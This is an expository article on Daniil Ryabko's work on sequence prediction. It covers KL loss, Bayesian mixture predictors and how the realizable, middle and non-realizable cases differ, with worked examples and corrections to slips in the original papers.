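# Daniil Ryabko on sequence prediction when the true source is inside or outside the model class

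## What changes when the true source is not in the model class?

Sequence prediction means forecasting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. The symbols may be coin tosses, letters of a text or daily movements of a stock price. A forecast assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. A forecaster usually starts from a class of models, such as all processes with a short memory. The standard theorems assume that one model in the class produced the data, which is often false in practice.

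Daniil Ryabko, a researcher in statistics and machine learning who did much of this work at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, studied what a predictor can achieve with and without the assumption that the true source is in the model class. He set out the theory in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2010) and *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (2011), then answered several of the questions they left open in four papers between 2015 and 2019. He collected the results in a short book, *Universal Time-Series Forecasting with Mixture Predictors* (2020), and revised its online text in April 2025.

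### Sources and predictors are the same kind of object

The oldest example is Laplace's. After k successes in n trials, his rule puts the probability of success on the next trial at (k+1)/(n+2). Applying it to the sunrise, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The sun always rises?* (2009), he counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history, all with a sunrise, and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule models the trials as independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and an astronomer has a better model of sunrises.

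Laplace's rule gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, so it also determines the probability of every finite string. If 1 stands for a success and 0 for a failure, the string 1, 1, 0 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one, which makes the rule a probability measure over infinite sequences. Any coin is also such a measure, so both Laplace's rule and a coin can be used either to generate data or to make forecasts.

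Ryabko's 2011 paper starts from this question. He takes an arbitrary set C of measures over sequences from a finite alphabet and interprets it in two ways, as the processes that may have generated the data and as the predictors to compete with. This turns questions from two separate literatures into questions about one set.

### How to score a predictor

Write ν for the source and ρ for the predictor. At each step the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities for the next symbol is

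Σₐ ν(a | past) · log₂ [ν(a | past) / ρ(a | past)],

where the sum runs over the symbols a of the alphabet. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The loss Lₙ(ν, ρ) is the total of these divergences over the first n steps, averaged over the sequences that ν produces. The probability of a string is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, so the logarithms add up and the total collapses to

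Lₙ(ν, ρ) = E log₂ [ν(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ)],

with E the average over strings from ν. The unit is the bit, and it has a concrete meaning. As Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, recall, every predictor corresponds to a lossless compression scheme. The loss is, up to rounding, the expected number of extra bits that a file takes up when its code rests on ρ instead of ν. The loss vanishes if Lₙ(ν, ρ)/n tends to zero.

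Laplace's rule passes this test on every coin. Let B be the number of strings of length n that contain exactly k ones. Multiplying the rule's successive predictions gives each of these strings probability 1/[(n+1)B]. A coin also gives all B strings the same probability, which is at most 1/B because the probabilities sum to at most 1. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most n+1, so the loss is at most log₂(n+1) whatever the coin's bias, or less than ten bits over 1,000 tosses.

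Ryabko also uses a much stricter standard, which requires the total variation distance between the source and the predictor to tend to zero with probability one. This distance is the largest difference |ν(A | past) − ρ(A | past)| over all future events A, including those that depend on the whole infinite future. Laplace's rule fails this standard. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.3, and let A be the event that the long-run frequency of ones is exactly 0.3. A has probability one under the true source. But Laplace's rule spreads its probability smoothly over all frequencies, so it gives A probability zero after any number of tosses. Ryabko shows that no predictor meets this standard for all coins at once, and concludes that it is probably too strong for many practical purposes. Average KL loss is a weaker standard because it measures only one-step-ahead forecasts, averaged over time.

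### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Even under the weaker standard, no predictor works for every source. For any predictor ρ of binary sequences, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we choose the symbol that ρ considers less probable given the symbols chosen so far, breaking ties arbitrarily. That symbol has probability at most 1/2 under ρ, so ρ gives the first n symbols together a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the source produces this sequence with certainty, it gives those n symbols probability one, and the loss of ρ is −log₂ ρ(x₁…xₙ), which is at least n bits. With an alphabet of m symbols, the same construction gives a loss of at least log₂ m bits per symbol.

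The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple. Against Laplace's rule, with ties settled in favour of 0, the construction produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits on the first 1,000 symbols. A predictor that uses the previous symbol would lose almost nothing on this sequence, but a different sequence defeats that predictor.

Anyone who wants a guarantee must therefore give something up. One can restrict the sources, or one can stop asking for a small loss and ask only to do as well as some set of rivals. The second option needs a notion of regret. The regret of ρ against a comparison predictor μ, on the source ν, is

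Lₙ(ν, ρ) − Lₙ(ν, μ).

It vanishes if its average per symbol does not stay above zero in the limit. Regret can be negative, since ρ may beat μ.

### The three problems

Ryabko's 2011 paper sets out three tasks and illustrates them with Markov chains, processes in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. Let C be the set of all Markov chains with finitely many states and stable long-run frequencies.

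In the realizable case, the forecaster knows that some chain in C generates the data, but not which one, and wants a predictor whose loss vanishes on every member of C. This problem is solved for Markov chains and for finite-memory processes, which are stationary processes whose next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. The largest classical example is the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change when time is shifted. Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor for this class in 1988.

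Some classes are so rich that no predictor's loss vanishes on every member. The sensible target for such a class C is the minimax value, the smallest worst-case average loss that any predictor can guarantee over all sources in C. If C contains every deterministic binary sequence, this value is one bit per symbol, because the construction above rules out anything lower and forecasting 1/2 at every step achieves it. Ryabko (2017), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, gives a less extreme example, a source that switches often and without warning from one coin to another.

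The middle case assumes only that some Markov chain predicts the data well, not that the data are Markovian. The source may lie outside C, but at least one member of C has vanishing loss on it, and the predictor's loss should vanish too. For example, a coin that starts out biased and gradually becomes fair is not in C, because its probabilities change with time, but the fair coin is in C and its loss on this source vanishes. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process …*, argue that this case is closer to what practitioners have in mind. People who fit a finite-memory model to human writing don't think that writers obey it. They hope that it forecasts well enough, but theorems about the realizable case don't cover this situation.

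In the non-realizable case the forecaster assumes nothing about the source, which may be any measure. If C is the set of Markov chains, for example, every member may predict the source badly, but the forecaster understands Markov chains well and wants to use whatever they can capture in the data. The predictor must do at least as well as each member of C, on every source. The 2011 paper compares the predictor's limiting average loss with that of each member of C. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, uses a slightly more demanding criterion, the limiting average of the regret, which is the difference between the two losses.

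The 2011 paper calls the middle case "non-realizable" and the last case "fully agnostic". The term "middle case" comes from the later book.

A solution to the non-realizable case also solves the middle case, because a predictor that matches every member of C matches the member whose loss vanishes. A solution to the middle case also solves the realizable case, because every member of C predicts itself with zero loss. Whether the three tasks differ depends on the standard of prediction.

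### Mixtures and what they cost

The usual way to build one predictor from many is to average them. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be measures from C and w₁, w₂, … positive weights that add up to one. The mixture predictor φ gives each string the probability

φ(x₁…xₙ) = w₁μ₁(x₁…xₙ) + w₂μ₂(x₁…xₙ) + …

In Bayesian terms the weights are a prior. The forecast for the next symbol is again an average of the components' forecasts, but the weights have moved. After a given past, component k has the posterior weight

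wₖμₖ(past) / φ(past),

so a component gains weight when it gave the past a higher probability than the mixture as a whole did. A prior can also be continuous, with an integral in place of the sum. Laplace's rule is the mixture of all coins with a uniform prior on the bias.

Mixtures come with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the source. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so φ(x₁…xₙ) is at least wₖμₖ(x₁…xₙ) on every string. Divide ν(x₁…xₙ) by both sides, take logarithms and average over strings from ν. The result is the mixture inequality:

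Lₙ(ν, φ) ≤ Lₙ(ν, μₖ) + log₂(1/wₖ).

On data from any source, the mixture's loss exceeds component k's by at most log₂(1/wₖ) bits. This penalty does not grow with n, so its average per symbol tends to zero. If C is countable, one mixture can give every member a positive weight, and that mixture solves all three problems. Ryabko suggests the weights 1/(k(k+1)), which limit the penalty to about 40 bits even for the millionth model on the list.

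A mixture of two coin models illustrates the inequality. One model gives 1 a probability of 0.2, the other 0.6, and the prior gives each a weight of one half. The true source is a fair coin, so both models are wrong. The divergence per toss is 0.322 bits for the 0.2 model and 0.029 bits for the 0.6 model, or about 322 and 29 bits over 1,000 tosses. The inequality caps the mixture's loss at one bit more than the better model's, about 30 bits, and after 1,000 tosses the loss is very close to that cap. The mixture's regret per toss goes to zero, but its loss per toss stays near 0.029 bits, because nearly all the posterior weight goes to the 0.6 model and the forecasts settle near 0.6 instead of 0.5.

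Combining the same two models with fixed weights of 1/4 and 3/4 at every step would give the correct forecast, 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. Bayesian updating instead averages the probabilities that the models give to whole sequences, so over a long sequence almost all the weight shifts to the less inaccurate model. The guarantee is that the mixture will match its best component, which can leave a permanent error when every component is wrong.

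The inequality also gives no bound for a component with zero prior weight. Laplace's rule mixes uncountably many coins and gives no single coin a positive weight, so its guarantee needed the separate counting argument above, and the resulting bound grows logarithmically with n. For an arbitrary uncountable class, such an argument may not be available. Some mixture is always near-optimal in the realizable case, but every mixture can fail in the non-realizable case.

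### The contrast with prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice is a machine learning theory that makes no assumptions about the source. In each round, experts announce their forecasts, the forecaster combines them into one, the outcome appears, and everyone incurs a loss based on their forecast and the outcome. The forecaster aims for a small regret against the best expert, whatever the sequence. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi study, forecasts are probabilities and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the symbol that occurred. An equal-weight mixture of N experts then has a regret of at most ln N on every sequence, a bound they credit to De Santis, Markowski and Wegman. This is the mixture inequality with w = 1/N, in natural logarithms.

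Ryabko's loss, unlike the expert-advice loss, depends on the true probabilities, which nobody observes. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, anyone can work out the expert-advice loss, but the KL loss also requires the true probability of rain that day. A reviewer of the 2011 paper called expert advice "prequential", meaning that it judges forecasts only against the outcomes that follow, and said that Ryabko's setting is not. Ryabko accepts that this makes his version harder in one respect, but defends it for problems such as game playing and market analysis, where one may want to reward the forecast closer to the true probability even if both forecasts lead to the same bet. His loss also keeps sources and predictors the same kind of object. Ryabko and Ryabko note that the middle case would otherwise be difficult even to formulate.

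The gap is narrower for regret than for loss. Subtracting the loss of μ from the loss of ρ cancels the unknown probabilities of ν, leaving E log₂ [μ(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ)]. Anyone can compute the quantity inside the average from the data. A regret bound that holds on every sequence, like ln N, therefore holds for every source too. The size of the class matters more. Work on expert advice mostly deals with finite sets of experts or with families that have a convenient structure. Ryabko allows any set of measures, and when the set is uncountable, no prior can give all its members a positive weight.

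## Are the three prediction problems really different?

The answer in Ryabko's 2011 paper depends on how we measure error. If the forecaster has to predict the whole future accurately in total variation, any predictor that solves one of the three problems solves the other two. If we measure error by average KL loss, the middle case is strictly harder than the realizable case, and the non-realizable case is harder still.

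### In total variation there is only one problem

Whether a predictor succeeds in total variation depends on which events it gives probability zero. A source ν is absolutely continuous with respect to a predictor ρ if every event with probability zero under ρ also has probability zero under ν. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this condition, the predictor's probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents the theorem as a result about two people with different prior beliefs who come to agree after watching the same data. Kalai and Lehrer extended this work in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1992), with games and economies in mind. Ryabko credits them with the converse, that prediction in total variation fails without absolute continuity.

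To see why the converse holds, suppose that an event A has positive probability under ν and zero under ρ. The probability of A under ρ stays at zero however much data arrives. But in the runs where A occurs, its true probability given the data so far tends to one, so the distance between source and predictor also tends to one, the largest value it can take.

Ryabko shows that in each run the distance tends either to zero or to one. For example, suppose a source picks one of two coins at random and then tosses it forever. One coin lands 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the predictor always assigns probability 0.3 to a 1. The distance tends to zero in the half of runs where the source picked the 0.3 coin, and to one in the rest. Ryabko defines the asymptotic loss as the smallest bound on this limit that holds with probability one, so the loss here is 1. In general,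 the loss is 0 if the source is absolutely continuous with respect to the predictor and 1 if it is not.

A short argument shows that the three problems are equivalent. Let ρ solve the realizable case for C, so that every member of C is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ. Let ν be any source, inside C or not, and let μ be any member of C. If the loss of μ on ν is 1, ρ cannot do worse. If it is 0, then ν is absolutely continuous with respect to μ. Since μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, and absolute continuity is transitive, ν is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, so the loss of ρ on ν is also 0. Either way, ρ does at least as well as μ, so it also solves the non-realizable case and therefore the middle case.

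However, very few classes have a solution. The class of all coins, on which Laplace's rule already failed, has none. A predictor for all coins would have to give positive probability to every possible long-run frequency of ones, and there are uncountably many. At most ten frequencies can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability.

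A solution exists exactly when C is separable in total variation, meaning that some countable subset of C has members arbitrarily close to every measure in C. Every countable class is separable. An important example, which Ryabko's book takes from Solomonoff, is the set of all measures whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Some uncountable classes are also separable, such as all weighted averages of two given coins. The class of all coins is not separable, because the distance between any two different coins is one.

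### In average loss the problems come apart

Short-range forecasts can be good without absolute continuity. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives many cases in which they converge without it, if we ignore a negligible share of the time steps. Laplace's rule is a familiar example, since its average KL loss goes to zero for a coin of any bias.

But the weaker standard is also not transitive, and the equivalence depended on transitivity. Ryabko builds a class in which a predictor ρ has vanishing loss on μ, and μ has vanishing loss on ν, but ρ predicts ν as badly as possible.

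For each infinite binary sequence t, the class contains one model, γₜ. As long as the data have followed t, the model gives the next symbol of t the probability 1 − 1/(n+1) at step n. These probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Once the data depart from t, the model becomes a fair coin for good. The probability that γₜ gives to the first n symbols of t is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

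The model therefore loses log₂(n+1) bits on the first n symbols of t, or about 10 bits over 1,000 symbols. So every binary sequence has a model in the class whose loss on it vanishes. The middle case has no solution for this class, because a solution would need vanishing loss on every binary sequence, and any predictor loses at least 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 symbols of some sequence.

The realizable case does have one, and it is the fair coin. Data from γₜ follow t for 1,000 steps with probability of only 1/1,001, and after they depart from it the fair coin's forecasts are exactly right. Its loss comes only from the steps before the departure. The data are still on t before step k with probability 1/k, so the loss over n steps is the sum

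Σₖ (1/k) · [1 − h(1/(k+1))], for k from 1 to n,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. Ryabko's paper says that this loss never exceeds one bit, which is a slip. The sum passes one bit at n = 21, reaches about 4.5 bits at n = 1,000 and keeps growing like the natural logarithm of n. Divided by n it still tends to zero, so the conclusion stands.

The fair coin thus predicts γₜ, and γₜ predicts t, but the fair coin loses 1,000 bits on t. It can predict data from γₜ without any information about t, because those data almost always stop matching t early.

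Ryabko separates the middle case from the non-realizable case by using models that assign lower probabilities to their sequences. Each model now gives the next symbol of its sequence t a probability of 2/3 at every step. As before, if the data depart from t, the model gives each later symbol a probability of 1/2. On t, the model loses log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits per symbol, or about 585 bits over 1,000 symbols. Any predictor loses at least 1,000 bits on some t, so it does worse than the model for that t by at least 415 bits. This gap grows in proportion to n, so no predictor solves the non-realizable case.

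The fair coin solves the middle case for these two-thirds models. Suppose the model for t has vanishing loss on some source ν. Then the probability that data from ν keep following t must tend to zero. Otherwise, in a fixed share of the runs, ν's probability for the next symbol of t would approach 1 while the model's stayed at 2/3, and the model would lose about 0.585 bits at each step. So the expected number of steps for which the data follow t is a vanishing fraction of n. On each of those steps the fair coin loses at most log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits more than the model, and on all other steps the two forecasts are identical, so the fair coin's loss vanishes too.

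### Finite-memory processes have a solution in all three cases

Ryabko himself calls these two classes artificial. For finite-memory processes, a class in practical use, one predictor solves all three problems. The proof measures how far apart two processes are by comparing them on every string:

d(μ₁, μ₂) = lim sup of (1/n) · max |log₂ [μ₁(x₁…xₙ) / μ₂(x₁…xₙ)]|,

where the maximum runs over all strings of length n. If d is small, the two processes give nearly the same log-probability per symbol to any long string, whatever produced it.

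Suppose that some countable subset of C comes arbitrarily close to every member of C in this sense. Let φ be a mixture that gives every element μₖ of the subset a positive weight wₖ. Take any source ν, any member μ of C and any ε > 0, and choose a μₖ whose distance from μ is below ε. By the mixture inequality, for all large n,

Lₙ(ν, φ) ≤ Lₙ(ν, μₖ) + log₂(1/wₖ) ≤ Lₙ(ν, μ) + εn + log₂(1/wₖ).

The last term is a constant, so the average regret against μ is at most ε in the limit. Because ε can be as small as we like, φ does at least as well as every member of C on every source.

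We still need to find the countable subset. A binary process with memory k has 2ᵏ parameters, one for each possible block of k preceding symbols, and the processes with rational parameters are countable. Rounding a parameter to a nearby rational usually has little effect. For example, coins with bias 1/√2 ≈ 0.70711 and 0.707 assign any sequence of 1,000 symbols log-probabilities that differ by at most about half a bit. Parameters equal to 0 or 1 are an exception, because a model that gives a symbol probability zero is infinitely far from one that gives it probability 0.0001. Ryabko's proof treats the distance as continuous in the parameters and doesn't address this case. But 0 and 1 are rational, so the approximating process can match them exactly.

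This separability condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ryabko's counterexample is the set of all deterministic binary sequences that, for every n, have fewer than √n zeros among their first n symbols. There are uncountably many such sequences, and any two are infinitely far apart, yet a single predictor's loss per symbol goes to zero on all of them. It gives 0 the probability 1/(n+1) at step n (Ryabko writes 1/n, which would wrongly make 0 certain at the first step). On a million symbols, its total loss is at most about 20,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per symbol. This predictor also solves the non-realizable case, because a deterministic model has infinite loss on any source other than its own sequence, so the predictor only needs to match each model on that sequence.

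### Stationary processes have a solution only in the realizable case

The same mixture of finite-memory processes with rational parameters also predicts every stationary process, by an argument in Ryabko's book. Let hₖ be the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol given the previous k symbols and the true probabilities. As k grows, hₖ falls towards a limit, the uncertainty that remains given the entire past. The best model with memory k has a per-symbol loss equal to the difference between hₖ and this limit. A long enough memory makes this loss as small as we like, and the mixture contains a model close to the best one for every k.

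This approximation holds only on average, and only for data that the stationary process itself generates, whereas the finite-memory proof needed two processes to agree on every string. In the non-realizable case the data can come from any source, and a stationary process can predict well on strings it would almost never produce.

Ryabko's 2011 paper uses this to show that the non-realizable case has no solution for stationary processes. A hidden Markov chain moves over the states 0, 1, 2, … From each state it moves up by one with probability 2/3 and drops back to 0 with probability 1/3. In state 0 the process outputs the letter a, and in any other state k it outputs the kth symbol of a binary sequence t. The process is stationary if the chain starts from its long-run distribution. It can then output the first 1,000 symbols of t by starting in state 1, which has probability 2/9, and moving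 up 999 times in a row. Its loss on those symbols is therefore at most about 587 bits, which is about two bits more than the loss of the two-thirds models. Every predictor loses at least 1,000 bits on some t.

That left the middle case open, because a model that loses 0.585 bits per symbol on t doesn't have vanishing loss there. Ryabko and Ryabko settled it in 2015 with a chain that becomes less likely to fall back the higher it climbs. Its states are 1, 2, 3, … From state j it moves up with probability j²/(j+1)² and otherwise returns to state 1. In state j the process outputs xⱼ, the jth symbol of an arbitrary binary sequence x. The probability of climbing from state 1 to state n without falling back is

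1/4 × 4/9 × 9/16 × … × (n−1)²/n² = 1/n².

The chain takes π²/6 ≈ 1.64 steps on average to return to state 1. Because this average is finite, the chain has a stationary distribution, in which state 1 has probability 6/π² ≈ 0.61. The process outputs the first 1,000 symbols of x with probability at least 0.61/1,000², or about 0.6 in a million, so its loss on them is at most about 21 bits. The loss grows only like 2 log₂ n.

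Without the squares, the probabilities would be j/(j+1), as in Ryabko's γₜ models. The loss would be even smaller, but the average return time would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the chain would have no stationary distribution.

As a source, this process looks little like x. It spends 61% of its time in state 1 and usually outputs only a short opening piece of x before starting again. It still predicts x well because its loss depends only on the probability it gives to the symbols that actually occur. It gives them a probability of 0.6 in a million, which is vastly more than the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ given by a fair coin.

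Since x was arbitrary, for every binary sequence there is a stationary process whose loss on it vanishes. Assuming that some stationary model predicts the data well excludes no sequence, so a solution to the middle case would need vanishing loss on every sequence, which is impossible. The same construction works for averaged absolute or squared error as well as for KL loss.

The 2015 proof also settles a conjecture from the 2011 paper. Ryabko had conjectured that the middle case has no solution for the class of all stationary processes but has one for a smaller class, the functions of stationary ergodic Markov chains with countably many states. (In an ergodic chain, long-run frequencies are the same in every run.) The proof confirms the first half. It also refutes the second, because every process it constructs is a function of one such chain. Ryabko and Ryabko point out that their theorem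 already holds for countable-state hidden Markov chains, though they don't mention the conjecture. They add that the finite-memory proof extends to hidden Markov chains with finitely many states, so the middle case has a solution when the number of hidden states is finite but not when it can be infinite.

### How many sequences can a class predict well?

All of these impossibility proofs use individual sequences, and each class fails because its members, taken together, predict too many sequences too well. Daniil Ryabko gives an exact condition for a version of the non-realizable case that compares predictors only on individual sequences, each at the lengths where its loss per symbol is lowest. He measures the size of a set of sequences by its Hausdorff dimension, which for binary sequences ranges from 0 for any countable set to 1 for the set of all sequences. The sequences with a 0 at every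 even position, for instance, have dimension 1/2, and a predictor built for this pattern loses half a bit per symbol on them. Boris Ryabko showed in 1986 that the sequences on which a single predictor loses at most α bits per symbol have dimension at most α. Daniil Ryabko's 2011 theorem is that one predictor can match every member of C on every binary sequence if and only if C as a whole obeys the same limit, meaning that for each α between 0 and 1, the sequences on which the best member loses at most α bits per symbol have dimension at most α. Finite-memory processes meet this condition. The two-thirds models violate it at α = 0.585, because the best model loses at most that much on every sequence, and the set of all sequences has dimension 1. Stationary processes violate it even at α = 0.

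## When is a Bayesian mixture as good as any other predictor?

In the realizable case, some Bayesian mixture is always as good as any other predictor, apart from a correction that grows only logarithmically. This is true even though a good predictor for a class C may be unlike every member of C. For example, the fair coin has vanishing loss on all the γₜ models but is not one of them. Any single model γₛ can replace the fair coin, because data from another model soon depart from s, and γₛ then becomes a fair coin, so its loss also vanishes. Ryabko proved that such a replacement exists for every class and every predictor, if we allow mixtures of countably many members of the class.

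### From vanishing loss to a bound at every step

Ryabko proved in 2010 that if some predictor's loss vanishes on every member of a class C, then so does the loss of some mixture w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …, where all the μₖ come from C. The class may be uncountable, so the mixture may have to predict many members to which it gives no weight. For example, a mixture of coins with rational biases can also predict every coin with an irrational bias.

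The 2010 theorem doesn't apply when the minimax value is positive, which happens when part of the process is arbitrary. For instance, prices might be predictable after a sharp fall but arbitrary at other times. In 2017 Ryabko removed this restriction by proving that, for every class C, some mixture of countably many members attains the minimax value. He also proved the stronger result that, for any predictor ρ, there is a mixture whose limiting average loss is no larger than ρ's on each member of C.

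The minimax value can be hard to calculate. One of Ryabko's examples is the class of sources that switch without warning from one coin to another, with a long-run frequency of switches of at most α. He gives the value as α(1 − ½ log₂ α), or 0.043 bits per symbol for one switch in 100 tosses. This is too low, because it includes the loss from learning each new coin's bias but not the loss from not knowing when the switches occur. Some coins always land the same way, so the class contains every binary sequence that changes from one symbol to the other at most once per 100 symbols on average. There are about 2^(0.081n) such strings of length n, so any predictor loses at least about 0.081 bits per symbol on some of them. The theorem still holds, because it doesn't require knowing the value.

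Both theorems concern the limit, and a mixture could satisfy them while doing badly for a very long time. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, ruled this out. For any class C and any rival ρ, there is a mixture φ of members of C such that

Lₙ(μ, φ) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

for every μ in C and every n. The last term grows no faster than a multiple of log log n. For a binary alphabet, the explicit bound in the proof puts the whole correction at about 100 bits for 1,000 symbols and about 190 bits for a million. Per symbol, that is a drop from 0.1 bits to 0.0002.

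The two later theorems assume nothing about C, and the 2010 theorem assumes only that some predictor's loss vanishes on every member. The members can have any kind of dependence between symbols, and C needs no parameters or notion of distance between members. C need not even be measurable, so there may be no consistent way to assign it a probability. An ordinary continuous prior requires measurability, but a countable sum doesn't. The guarantees also hold for every member, whereas many results about Bayesian predictors hold only with prior probability one and so allow failures on any set of members with prior probability zero. Ryabko cites classical work by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showing that such failures occur and that in some sense most priors lead to them, while he proves only that at least one good prior exists.

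### A mixture of deterministic sequences

A mixture can succeed even when its components look useless. For example, let C contain one deterministic model for each binary sequence in which the long-run frequency of 1s is one third. Predicting with a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3 loses h(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits per symbol on every one of these sequences. This is the minimax value, because the coin produces such sequences with probability one, and no predictor's average loss on them can be below the coin's entropy.

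Each model in C gives its own sequence probability one and every other sequence probability zero. A countable mixture includes only countably many of these sequences. On any sequence it leaves out, each component eventually disagrees with the data. But the mixture can have infinitely many components, and we can choose them so that at every n at least one still agrees with the data.

About 2⁹¹² strings of 999 symbols contain exactly 333 ones. For each of these strings, we pick a member of C that begins with it, and we divide a total weight of 1/(999 × 1,000) equally among the members picked. The mixture then loses at most 932 bits on each string, 912 for the number of strings and 20 for the weight given to this length. The coin loses 917 bits on each.

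We do the same for every other length n, with total weight 1/(n(n+1)). The frequency of 1s in a sequence from the class may be only close to one third at any given n, so we also reserve weight for strings whose frequency is within 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of one third. As n grows, the extra loss per symbol from these weights becomes negligible, and we can use ever narrower tolerances, so the mixture's average loss approaches 0.918 bits on every sequence in the class. This is a slightly simplified version of Ryabko's construction, which uses only lengths that are powers of two.

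### How the general proof works

The general proof also chooses members separately for each n, but it uses the rival ρ to determine which strings they should cover.

1. **Compare likelihoods.** For each member μ and each string of length n, compute the ratio of μ's probability to ρ's. Set aside the strings whose ratio is below 1/n. Their total probability under μ is less than 1/n, because the probabilities that ρ gives them add up to at most one.

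2. **Group strings by ratio.** Divide the remaining strings into k bands, so that the ratio is nearly constant within each band. With k close to n/log log n, the ratio varies within a band by a factor of only about log₂ n for a binary alphabet. Call its approximate value R.

3. **Cover each band greedily.** Every member of C has its own set of strings in the band. Choose the member whose set has the largest probability under ρ, then the member whose set adds the most new probability, and so on. The added pieces don't overlap and never increase in size, so the lth piece has probability at most 1/l under ρ. After l choices, whatever part of a member's set is still uncovered has probability at most 1/l under ρ. In this band μ's probabilities are about R times ρ's, so the uncovered strings have probability at most about R/l under μ. About Rkn choices bring this down to 1/(kn), or 1/n for all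 k bands together.

4. **Weight and sum.** Give the lth chosen member a weight proportional to 1/(l log² l), then add up the results over all bands, all k and all n, again with slowly decreasing weights. A covered string belongs to the set of one of the first Rkn members chosen. That member's weight may be as small as 1/R, apart from powers of n, but it gives the string about R times the probability that ρ does. The two factors of R cancel, so the mixture gives the string at least ρ's probability divided by roughly n⁸.

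The logarithm of n⁸ is the 8 log₂ n in the theorem. One factor of n comes from the cutoff at 1/n in the first step, and the other seven come from the weights. The uncovered strings have a total probability of at most 2/n under μ. To limit the loss on them, Ryabko adds to the mixture, for every n and every string of length n that C can produce, a member of C that gives the string at least half the highest probability any member of C gives it. The mixture then never loses much more than n bits on a binary string of length n, so the uncovered strings add only a constant to the expected loss.

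In the example of the deterministic sequences, ρ is the coin with bias 1/3 and R is about 2⁹¹⁷ at n = 999. The list of chosen members is so long that the small prior weight on a member can add about 917 bits to the mixture's loss. But the right member gives the data probability one, so the mixture loses little more than the coin.

Grouping strings by ratio allowed Ryabko to go beyond the 2010 theorem. The older proof used only the fact that each chosen member does about as well as the rival on the strings it covers. It therefore counted the rival's loss twice, once for the member's own forecasts and once for its place on the list. As a result, it could guarantee only twice the minimax value, which made no difference when the loss vanished because twice zero is zero.

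Ryabko extends the argument from a single rival to the minimax value. There are rivals ρ₁, ρ₂, … whose worst-case losses approach this value, though it isn't obvious in advance that any predictor attains it. He matches each rival with a mixture and then combines these mixtures into one. By the mixture inequality, the combined mixture is as good in the limit as each rival, so it attains the minimax value.

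### Finding the prior

Whether a mixture succeeds can depend on its weights as well as its components. Ryabko gives an example in which model k outputs k zeros and then only ones, for k = 1, 2, 3, … The source outputs zeros forever. After 1,000 symbols, only the models with k ≥ 1,000 are still consistent with the data, and the mixture's loss is the negative logarithm of their total weight. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², this loss is about 11 bits, and it grows only like log₂ n, where n is the number of symbols. If the weights are 2⁻ᵏ, the loss is 999 bits. The first mixture predicts the source even though each of its components eventually fails, while the second fails completely.

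The choice of positive weights doesn't affect whether a Bayesian mixture succeeds in total variation. Success depends only on which events the mixture gives probability zero, and those are the same for any positive weights.

Ryabko's proof doesn't provide a practical way to find good weights or components. It starts from a rival predictor that already performs well, then searches the whole class for the best next member, for every band and every n. The theorem does narrow the search, since a forecaster who wants a near-optimal predictor for C can consider only mixtures of C's members. Ryabko says the most important direction for further research is finding a general method for constructing the prior.

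Explicit constructions exist for some classes. In the 2010 paper, Ryabko takes the highest probability that any member of C gives each string of length n, and calls the sum of these maxima cₙ. Dividing the maxima by cₙ gives the normalized maximum likelihood distribution, which loses at most log₂ cₙ bits on every member. Combining these distributions for all n, with weights proportional to 1/n², adds about 2 log₂ n bits to the loss. The resulting predictor has vanishing loss on all of C if log₂ cₙ grows more slowly than n.

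For coins, cₙ is at most n+1, so the construction's loss is at most about 31 bits on 1,000 tosses. For stationary processes, cₙ is at least 2ⁿ/n, which makes the bound useless, even though a predictor with vanishing loss exists. The predictors built this way are not generally mixtures of members of C, but by the finite-time theorem, some mixture does nearly as well.

### Why a constant correction is not always enough

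The 8 log₂ n term cannot be replaced with a constant, even though the mixture inequality has a constant penalty. Ryabko's counterexample is the class of all binary sequences with finitely many 1s, each treated as a deterministic model. This class is countable, so a mixture that gives every member a positive weight has a bounded loss on each of them. The comparison predictor is the fair coin, which loses one bit per symbol on every sequence in the class.

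Yet for every mixture and every large n, there is a member on which the fair coin is ahead at time n. Let εₙ be the total weight that the mixture gives to sequences with a 1 at position n or later. This weight tends to zero, because every sequence in the class has only finitely many 1s. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings of length n that end in 1, and together they have probability at most εₙ under the mixture. At least one of them therefore has probability at most εₙ/2ⁿ⁻¹. On a member that begins with this string, the mixture loses at least

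n − 1 + log₂(1/εₙ)

bits, while the fair coin loses n. The difference is at least log₂(1/εₙ) − 1, which grows without limit.

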